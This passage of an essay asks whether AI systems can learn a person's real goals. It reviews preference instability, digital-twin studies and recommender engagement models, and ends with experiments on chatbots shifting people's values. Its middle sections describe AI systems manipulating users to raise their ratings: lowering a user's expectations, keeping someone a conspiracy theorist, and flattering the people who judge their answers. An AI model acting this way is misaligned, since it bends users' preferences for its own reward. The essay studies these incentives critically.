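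The study lasted only days, and the participants were not doctors and their choices did not affect anyone's treatment. About seven in ten recruits dropped out or failed attention checks. Those who remained were probably more careful than average, so the true rate of instability may be higher.

### Evidence for steadier goals

The same experiments also provide considerable evidence that people do have settled preferences. In the easiest kidney cases, participants gave their usual answer about 94% of the time. Nearly all the business students ranked the two computer accessories in the same order, and did the same with the two wines, whatever their social security numbers. People are least steady when they have to make a close choice or put an exact figure on something.

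Choosing also seems to have less effect on strong preferences. People often come to like an option more after picking it, but according to research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Mara might come to prefer one of two equally appealing jobs after choosing it, but ticking a box probably wouldn't make her want to leave her father's town.

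Broad values appear steadier still. The research that Kanwal and Tran review finds that people in many cultures organise their values around the same few concerns, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and that these persist, typically changing only over years or generations. Older people tend to care more about close relationships, and societies change as people who grew up in safer or poorer times replace their elders. Much of this evidence concerns whole populations, which can stay the same on average while individuals change in opposite directions. Broad values also leave most decisions open. Mara could value security all her life and still not know whether it means a pension or a skill she would keep if she lost her job.

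People can also change their minds without changing their goals. If Mara wants to be a nurse until she learns what night shifts are like, she wanted bearable hours all along, and only her beliefs about the job have changed. A system that kept to her first answer would be acting on her mistaken belief about the hours.

### Which of Mara's goals look settled

On this evidence, Mara probably has settled views about jobs that are clearly better or worse than others, about a few firm commitments, and about what matters to her in general. An AI can reasonably look for these by asking her or by studying what she has done. She is much less likely to have a settled view of how much of one thing she values would make up for another, such as how much pay would make up for an hour's commute. She may not have a settled explanation of her past choices either.

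Mara's request depends on such a rate of exchange. If the weights for interest and free time add up to 10, the fascinating job from the earlier examples (9 for interest, 3 for free time) beats the duller one (4 and 9) only when interest has a weight above about 5.5. If her answers put that weight between 3 and 5, a system can conclude that the duller job suits her better. If they range from 5 to 6, which job comes out ahead depends on when the system asked her.

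The system could average her answers. With a weight of 5.5, the fascinating job wins 63 to 62.5. If her answers vary randomly around a real preference, averaging more of them would give a more accurate estimate of it. If she has never settled the question, the average only summarizes what she said on several evenings, and a half-point difference gives her no reason to change careers.

Mara has had eleven years to think about her work, whereas few of the people in these experiments had considered what a keyboard or an unpleasant noise was worth to them. Her preferences about jobs may be firmer than theirs. But she has done only one job in that time, so she knows much more about what she dislikes in claims work than about how she would weigh the attractions of work she has never tried.

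## Whether predicting a person means understanding their goals

Mara has never tried most of the jobs she might take, but an AI system could try to predict how she would react to them. For this kind of purpose, researchers build *digital twins*, which are language models that receive data on one person and answer questions as that person would. Mara's twin could rate a thousand openings exactly as she would and still not identify what she wants, because some of her ratings might come from habit or from false beliefs about the jobs, and the twin would reproduce those as well.

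### Answering a survey for someone else

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their lives and views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games.

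In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview and answered 150 survey questions in their place. The researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis for the answers | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
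| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Because people's own answers change, researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency. This *normalised accuracy* is 72.8/79.5, or about 0.92, for the best twins in the table. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives lower figures from an earlier version of the study: 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, 0.83 with interviews alone and 0.74 with demographic facts.

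A program that gave everyone the most common answer would have a normalised accuracy of 0.75 without using any information about individuals, so these numbers are less impressive than they sound. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that program's accuracy and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The gap is 20.2 percentage points. The best twins close 13.5 of them, or about two thirds, while twins with only demographic facts close about a twentieth.

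A twin's normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Mara gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time, but a twin that always gives her usual answer will match hers 90% of the time. Dividing 90 by 82 gives a normalised accuracy of 1.10. A twin can therefore be a better guide to someone's usual answer than asking the person once more. If Mara has never settled the question and so has no usual answer, the twin cannot have this advantage.

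Some of the twins' success comes from looking up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss. Mara's twin could similarly infer that she would reject a job 300 miles from her father, even if nobody had asked her about moving.

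The twins did much worse at the games, in which players made decisions such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how these affect their behaviour when something is at stake. This is a serious limitation for a careers adviser. Mara can say in an interview that money matters little to her, but she won't find out how little until she is offered a job she likes at lower pay.

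### Guessing the typical person

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins of people. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on their personalities, finances and reasoning, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original twins were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% as consistent with people's answers as the people themselves were. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested, including the effect of anchors on people's estimates.

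Results are similar for newer models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six of them on the same data. Their accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and they reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects. They often failed because their answers were more sensible than people's. The anchor hardly affected their estimates of the number of countries in Africa, and several models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54. In a vaccination scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse, but for most models, the twins refused less than 10% of the time.

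A twin can also be accurate while revealing little about the person. Suppose Mara and four colleagues rate a job with a lot of travel on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. A program that guesses 4 for everyone misses by 0.8 on average. Since the largest possible miss is 6, studies of this kind would give it an accuracy of about 87%. But it can't distinguish the colleague who hates travelling from the one who loves it, and those are the two people whose feelings about travel should affect the advice they get.

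*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found something like this when it compared twins from the 500-question dataset with the people they represented. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, across 164 outcomes, twins with a person's full set of answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 73.4% for a model with no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the twins had perfectly predicted who scored higher than whom and by how much. For 94% of the outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

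In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a test of personality. They gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer would. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did adding more posts. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. They often predicted scores close to the average for people at the extremes, so the average error looked acceptable even though the models had learned little about unusual people. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old by now, and Facebook posts contain less about a person than a two-hour interview.

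Better data do seem to help. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, and their best model reached a correlation of 0.59 on questions it had not seen. Park and colleagues compared each of their twins with the real person and with a generic simulation given no information about that person. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Twins that also had the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. So a twin of Mara could probably reflect much of what is particular to her views, though the games suggest that it might reflect less of what is particular to her choices.

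Whether that is good enough depends on the question. Wang and colleagues ask when twins could replace some of the people in a study without making its conclusions less reliable. They point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged, but the answers would then give no information about any individual. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments, the twins often reproduced average effects but gave little information about who would respond more or less than average. Newer models and more background on each person helped in some respects, but did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need to ask. Mara's employer might learn something from twins about how a four-day week would affect its staff on average, but Mara needs to know how it would affect her.

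### When a longer visit is a worse one

Even if researchers solved these problems and could predict each individual almost perfectly, a system could still misunderstand what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl. The host is right that the guest will eat the next bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

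Their model applies this to websites. A user looks at one item after another, and two systems in the user's mind compete for control. The impulsive system reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective system thinks ahead, and it also decides whether to visit the site at all. Four numbers determine what happens:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to.
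- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user gets v from each item and gives up W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the reflective system has had enough but the impulsive system carries on. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives

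expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose Mara uses a careers site that sincerely wants to help her and judges its success by how much she reads. It shows her stories about people who quit their jobs, and she wants an average of five, so q is 0.8. Each story is worth 2 to her and takes time worth 1. The site can make the stories more or less gripping, which changes p:

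| p | Average number of stories she reads | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, Mara reads almost twice as much but gets only a fifth of the benefit. At p = 5/6, a visit lasts ten stories and gives her no net benefit. Above that, a visit would leave her worse off, so she abruptly stops visiting, as people sometimes delete an account they used every day. At p = 0.9, for example, a visit would last 14 stories and leave her worse off by 4. A site that maximises reading time will therefore settle at exactly p = 5/6.

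The site can't determine what is going wrong from reading time alone. If p were 0 and q were 8/9, Mara would also read nine stories on average, but the benefit to her would be 9 instead of 1. The site would record the same average in both cases and predict her next visit equally well.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down. If the value of a story were 2 + 0.8p, the benefit to Mara would rise from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then fall to 4.2 at p = 0.8. The site should therefore make its stories more gripping only up to a point, but her reading time would keep increasing beyond it.

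In the model, the reflective system's preferences count as the person's real ones. That is a normative assumption, like favoring what Alice wanted when she planned her walk over what she wanted when she smelled the doughnuts.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of mistake is very common. Engineers train a program to predict behaviour when what they care about is a state of mind, such as a preference or a judgement. They then test how well the program predicts the behaviour, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

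A program that reads X-rays usually learns from what radiologists said about earlier X-rays. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that perfectly predicts what radiologists say will also repeat their errors, although the hospital wanted their expertise. To remove the effect of tiredness, engineers would at least need to know how long each radiologist had been working. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no X-ray program that accounts for this.

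They compare the task to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to come back, then uses the physics of sound in water to convert that time into a distance. If the crew didn't know the physics, more echoes would not make up for it. In the equation y = Au + n, the crew knows the process A and can work back from the echo y to the object u. With Mara, y is what she does, u is what she wants, and A is her psychology, which nobody has an equation for.

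A study of Facebook found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after accounting for how much the posts interested the user. When the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, race made no such difference. People scroll through the feed quickly, and the algorithm had apparently learned from their automatic reactions. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same bias.

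This contrast also suggests a partial remedy. A system can compare a person's more deliberate actions with their less deliberate ones. If Mara clicks on every story about vineyards but never saves one, yet saves most of the advertisements for training jobs, her clicks are probably a poor guide to her goals. Companies can also ask a small number of users what they value on reflection, learn how that relates to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that "less prone to bias" does not mean unbiased, and that going further would require mathematical models of psychology that mostly don't exist yet.

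### What it costs to correct such a system

Users could also correct the algorithm themselves by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In this model, a user's reflective system decides whether to open an item, their impulsive system decides how long to stay, and the algorithm shows whatever it predicts will keep the user longest.

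Suppose the careers site can show Mara vineyard stories, each worth 8 to her, or practical advice, each piece worth 10. The stories hold her attention twice as long, and enough other users like them that the site shows them by default. If she skips a story, she loses 8 now and gains an extra 2 from every later item, once the site has understood. Skipping therefore pays only if she is thinking more than five items ahead, including the one she skips. In general, the number is

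r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) the value of the tempting one. If the stories were worth 9, she would have to think ten items ahead. The burden is thus heaviest when the tempting items are nearly as good as the better ones, though in that case she also loses less on each item by giving in. People who don't think far enough ahead open everything, and the site continues to show them what suits it.

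A "less of this" button would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance, because Mara could object to a story without giving up everything she gets from it. If that nuisance counts as 1, the threshold given by the formula in Shirali's paper falls from 5 items to 3.5.

These calculations assume that users know what each item is worth to them. Mara can train the site to stop showing her vineyards if she knows they waste her time. If she doesn't know whether the vineyards are a daydream or the start of a serious plan, she has no reason to skip or read them, and the site will learn from whatever she happens to do.

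### Inferring motives from screenshots

Some researchers have tried to infer people's motives directly. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes screenshots of someone's computer for several days. A language model first records observations, such as which documents the person opened. It then looks for groups of observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive to explain each group. One observation can belong to several groups, and so can support different motives. For example, doing a lot of administrative work might suggest a habit of taking on too much if the person has also been volunteering for more, or procrastination if important tasks remain unfinished. Finally, the model repeats the process on each day's results to find motives that persist.

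Nine people rated statements about themselves from this system and an earlier one, on a scale from −3 to 3. The earlier system's statements were mostly facts, such as that one participant was applying for doctoral programmes. The new system described the same participant as acting decisively when helping others but avoiding decisions about her own career. Participants gave the new statements an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for the old ones. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the old ones 1.72. That difference could be due to chance, but the study had too few participants to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

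The researchers then tested an AI agent called Dawn that used these statements to decide what help to offer. Twelve other people rated 140 suggestions for tasks they were working on, half from Dawn and half from an agent that knew only about the task. When a doctoral student was preparing a talk, the other agent offered to outline it. Dawn had inferred that she used AI partly to cope with pressure about gaps in her knowledge, and it offered to list questions her committee might ask and ways to answer them. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Dawn's suggestions 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs and the other agent's 3.84. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

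This is encouraging, and it is closer to what Mara needs than a prediction of her next click. But success was judged by whether people recognised themselves, and people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. The conclusion may have been true, or it may have been something many people would accept about themselves. Asking participants to rate statements about somebody else would help distinguish these possibilities.

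The system also made errors. It identified that one man's cooking with friends took time away from his research, and implied that this was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think anything was wrong. The system had described his behaviour correctly but treated research as his goal and cooking as a distraction. Another participant said that the system had watched her only during her spring holiday, so it described what she was like that week. Similarly, Mara's screenshots from a bad fortnight at the insurer might suggest a deep need to escape, when she mostly needed her colleague to come back from leave.

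### Naming a goal that the user left out

Researchers seldom know a real person's true motive. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) avoided this problem in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* by using artificial planning problems, in which they could choose the goals and hide some of them. In their example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The user didn't mention a second goal because they had a false belief about what the chatbot would do.

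In the experiments, each problem had two to six goals, such as getting one block on top of another. The model received some of these goals and the plan the user expected it to follow, and had to name all the goals. The plan contains strong clues, but it also produces results the user doesn't care about. If Mara's plan is to take an evening course, she will get a certificate, new acquaintances and fewer free evenings, and an observer has to work out which of these she wanted.

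None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told it to. Averaged over five kinds of problem, Qwen3.5-27B named 58% of the hidden goals without asking questions, and Gemma-4-26B named 39%. The researchers then had the models question another language model, which knew the goals and played the user. Gemma's figure rose to 54%, but Qwen's fell slightly, to 55%. After hearing the answers, both models more often invented goals that the user did not have. The share of answers with invented goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

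The simulated user caused part of the problem, because it sometimes gave false or confusing replies. At other times it listed the goals outright, which made the task too easy. The models were also small open ones, and leading models would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about judging a system by how many of a person's goals it identifies. If Mara has five goals, a system may list all five along with five she doesn't have, and then turn down a good job on her behalf to protect one of the goals she doesn't have.

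### What understanding would add

Suppose that Mara's twin predicts, correctly, that she will still be at the insurer in a year. At least three explanations would lead to that prediction. They part ways if the insurer moves her whole team to a city 100 miles away:

| Why she has stayed | What would serve her after the move |
|---|---|
| She is attached to her colleagues | Going with them |
| She wants to be near her father | A new job close to home |
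| She wrongly believes that nobody else would hire her | Accurate information about her chances, before she decides |

A system that understood Mara would know which kind of help to give her after the move, even if it had never seen her in that situation. This is partly a matter of predicting her in a wider range of circumstances, which researchers can test. The evidence so far is mixed. Park and colleagues ran five experiments that changed one detail of a situation, such as whether someone had meant to cause harm. Their best twins predicted well which changes would matter most to people, but typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold. Zhang and Ma gave twins the date and recent news from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, but this did not consistently improve their predictions of what people thought at the time. Mara's twin might therefore be right that she would enjoy a shorter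 commute but badly wrong about how much salary she should give up for it.

Even perfect predictions for every situation, as in Christiano's thought experiment, wouldn't be enough to understand a person's goals. In the last row of the table, the twin may predict that Mara will follow her team because she thinks she has no choice. Good advice would start by telling her that she does have a choice. To give that advice, a system must separate her goals from her habits and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't do this from her behaviour alone.

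A system can also mistake a person's goal for an error by being too rational. Twins tend to leave out human errors, but their choices are not necessarily the ones people would make if they thought more clearly. In Park and colleagues' games, the rational choice was defined as the one that earned the most money, yet someone who gives half of it to a stranger may have made no mistake. A twin that corrects such a person towards keeping the money has removed one of their goals. In the same way, a twin of Mara might "correct" her refusal of the promotion because the new post paid more.

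A system can be useful before it resolves all of this. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that it could act on behaviour that is a good guide to what someone wants and keep several explanations open when the behaviour is a doubtful guide, like a host who refills the salad without asking but hesitates over the crisps. With Mara, a system could safely take her many visits to her father as a sign that she wants to live near him, but it would need to be more cautious about what it infers from her eleven years at the same desk.

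## Whether an AI can help without steering the answer

A system that tries to learn what Mara wants may also change what she wants, even if only through the order in which it describes jobs. No helper can avoid this entirely, since a human careers adviser also has to mention one job before another.

An AI may also gain from pushing Mara in a particular direction. Suppose developers reward a system according to how satisfied its users say they are. Mara would like both absorbing work and free evenings, and she would rate the best job the system can find at 5 out of 10. If the system first persuades her that nobody gets both, she might rate an ordinary job near home at 8, so the system scores three points higher by lowering her expectations than by respecting them. This is an *influence incentive*, a reason, created by an AI's objective, to change what a person wants. If talking people out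 of difficult wishes raises their ratings, training on those ratings will tend to strengthen the habit, even if nobody intends any manipulation.

### When the reward function itself can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, like Kanwal and Tran, let a person's goal θ change in response to what an AI does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, θ covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so an action can be good by a person's current values but bad by their later ones.

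Such changes cause no difficulty if the same AI behavior is best under every set of values the person could come to have. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which values count.

In the main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original values. Each time the system shows them, the result is worth −100 by Bob's original values and +100 by his altered ones. Doing nothing while he has his original values is worth 0.

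Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories at all of H steps, and each step counts according to the values he has when it begins. The first step costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Over two steps this totals 0, no better than leaving him alone. Over three steps it totals 100, and over ten it totals 800. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, although he did not want this at the start.

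Engineers can give a system this objective without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender system trained to collect clicks over a long period is scored on what the user wants at the time of each click. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once, permanently. If the changed person would give higher rewards on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

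The arithmetic does not show that such a change is bad. Suppose Mara would rate her first month of teacher training at −100 but come to love it and rate every later month at +100. A friend who talked her into it would have the same effect on her total as the system has on Bob's, and she might always be grateful. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. One obvious difference is that conspiracy theories are mostly false, which the model does not represent.

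### Judging by the values a person starts with

One natural remedy is to judge every step by Bob's original values. Constant influence then scores −100H, and the system leaves him alone.

The remedy works badly if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. Each showing is then worth +100 by his starting values, so the system never stops. If he lost interest for some other reason, the system would draw him back in, because it would give no weight to his new wish for peace and quiet. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again every month might not help, since the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would answer as one.

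Mara could get stuck in the same way. On the first evening, she might believe that nobody over forty gets hired elsewhere, and want only a quieter desk at the insurer. A system that always served the values she held that evening would keep looking for quieter desks, and would have no reason to tell her anything that might make her want more.

An assistant that goes by a person's starting values can even have reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 to him. The assistant should still keep him writing if it goes by his original values.

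### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's values change. Some of them permit influence that people would object to, and the more cautious ones often leave the AI with nothing to do:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
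| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI can lock in a bad starting point, or make a later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help them develop better values than that, and may still influence them badly |
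| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing meets the condition |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | The AI is less capable and may still influence people in ways that pay at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
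| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Myopic reward, which counts only short-term results, prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others, so it may be less safe than it looks. A short-sighted system can't carry out a slow campaign to change someone, and it won't accept a loss now for a gain later. But it may use misleading headlines to get clicks, because the later loss of trust doesn't affect its reward. That was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

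The privileged reward covers idealisation, since one could treat whatever Mara would want after long reflection as the correct reward. The final reward resembles a common way of training language models, in which people judge finished answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models flatter people, because a model can earn a better judgement by pleasing the person who judges it.

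ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows the AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other beats, where beating means being at least as good by every set of values and better by at least one. Suppose Mara might come to care mainly about absorbing work or mainly about free evenings. Telling her the truth about her chances of being hired could be good by both sets of values, so the system may do it. Encouraging her to take a fascinating job with long hours would be good by one set and bad by the other, so the system may not do that. The rule is safe, but it doesn't help Mara with the choice she asked about.

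The model also depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning. If Mara asks for help and the system doesn't reply, she may conclude that her case is hopeless. If it lists the openings in alphabetical order, accountancy gets an advantage over teaching. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define in practice. They also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible values and how its actions would change them. Real systems have much less of this information, so helping without steering would remain difficult even if researchers could find out what people want.

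They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values should count. That is a fair point, but an AI, unlike an ordinary friend, can learn from millions of conversations what makes people give higher ratings.

### Chatbots with an opinion to promote

Whether these incentives matter in practice depends partly on how easily a conversation can change someone's mind. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, one chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it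 was below. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately afterwards and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly moved after the unrelated chats. The persuasive chats had a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people recommended. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

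The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme rating often give a less extreme one the next time anyway, so the ratings might have changed without it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They had also chosen acts that people in a pilot study considered moderately immoral, with only moderate confidence. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change lightly held judgements for two weeks, but not whether one could talk Mara out of living near her father.

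Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, chose a subject on which Americans often have firmer views. They had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots, which argued for cuts, argued for an increase or stayed neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the discussion. On average, ratings fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for an increase. The chatbot that argued for an increase clearly had a different effect from the neutral one, but the difference between the neutral one and the one that argued for cuts could easily be due to chance.

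Wise and colleagues also report a *backfire effect*, in which people moved away from the chatbot's position or became more committed to their own. They say that over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring an increase resisted in this way. But most of those who resisted kept the same rating and only argued for it more firmly. Only 7 of the 62 liberals who talked to that chatbot (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 9 of 68 (13%) who talked to the neutral one. So some participants clearly disliked being pushed, but the ratings are poor evidence that it moved them the other way.

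### Chatbots with no opinion to promote

Mara would probably use a system that nobody had told to change her mind. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied such conversations with 200 American adults. Each participant read, one at a time, three real dilemmas that other people had posted online, and wrote advice on each. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay.

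Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text in which the same models had restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used an AI for the first or third dilemma.

After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers compared how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, with how much they gave to social ones, such as security and concern for others. They measured the effect of a conversation as

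(change in the group that talked to an AI) − (change in the group that read the text)

All three models moved people towards personal values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. These shifts were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations of people's initial scores, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. Most of the shift came from a greater emphasis on achievement and power. By the third dilemma, the differences between the groups had almost disappeared.

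People's ratings of the AI did not predict how far they moved. Their advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice did not become more alike across participants, so someone who read only the advice could have missed that the whole group had moved in one direction.

The cause of the shift is less certain. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a cultural leaning towards personal achievement. That would fit earlier research on the models' answers, but this experiment did not test it. Participants also had nothing at stake, because the dilemmas were other people's.

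Participants did have something at stake in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). They entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

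Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. Based on the reported figures, the true effect of AI advice compared with none could plausibly range from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

Participants considered the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. The AI wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to decide for itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The people in this experiment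 may have influenced the AI more than it influenced them. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the people it was advising.

### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments differ in so many respects that their results need not conflict:

| Experiment | Instruction to the AI | Comparison | What people reported or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Change the person's rating | A chat about something unrelated | Ratings of the same acts | Shift still present after two weeks |
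| Wise and colleagues | Argue for more or less spending | A neutral chat about spending | Preferred level of spending | Small shifts on average |
| Rahman and colleagues | Help the person think, recommend nothing | Reading an AI text | General values | Shift gone by the next task |
| Maier and colleagues | Advise on the donation | Human advice or none | A split of real prize money | No clear difference |

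The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the results. A chatbot with a target can argue for it for five minutes, while one without a target may mostly agree with the user. The comparisons also matter. Teng and colleagues compared a persuasive discussion with no discussion of the act, so some of their effect may come from participants thinking about the act for longer. Rahman and colleagues measured only what a conversation added to reading an AI's text, so they would have missed any influence that the text alone also had.

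Two weeks later, Teng and colleagues asked people about the same eight acts. Participants may have remembered their new answers or an argument that still seemed good. Rahman and colleagues followed up with a new dilemma and new questions about values in general. The effect lasted two weeks in the first study and faded within half an hour in the second. Both results can be true, because someone can keep a changed opinion about a particular manager while their general priorities return to normal.

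Average donations could also hide changes in individuals. If an agreeable adviser makes generous people a little more generous and selfish people a little more selfish, the average may stay the same. Maier and colleagues also had people in the advice groups name an amount before the conversation, which may have made them reluctant to change it afterwards.

Even a temporary shift could matter for Mara. If a conversation raises the weight she gives to interest from 5 to 6, the fascinating job moves ahead of the duller one. Her weights might return to normal by the next morning, but she could already have resigned that evening.

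### Tests for acceptable influence

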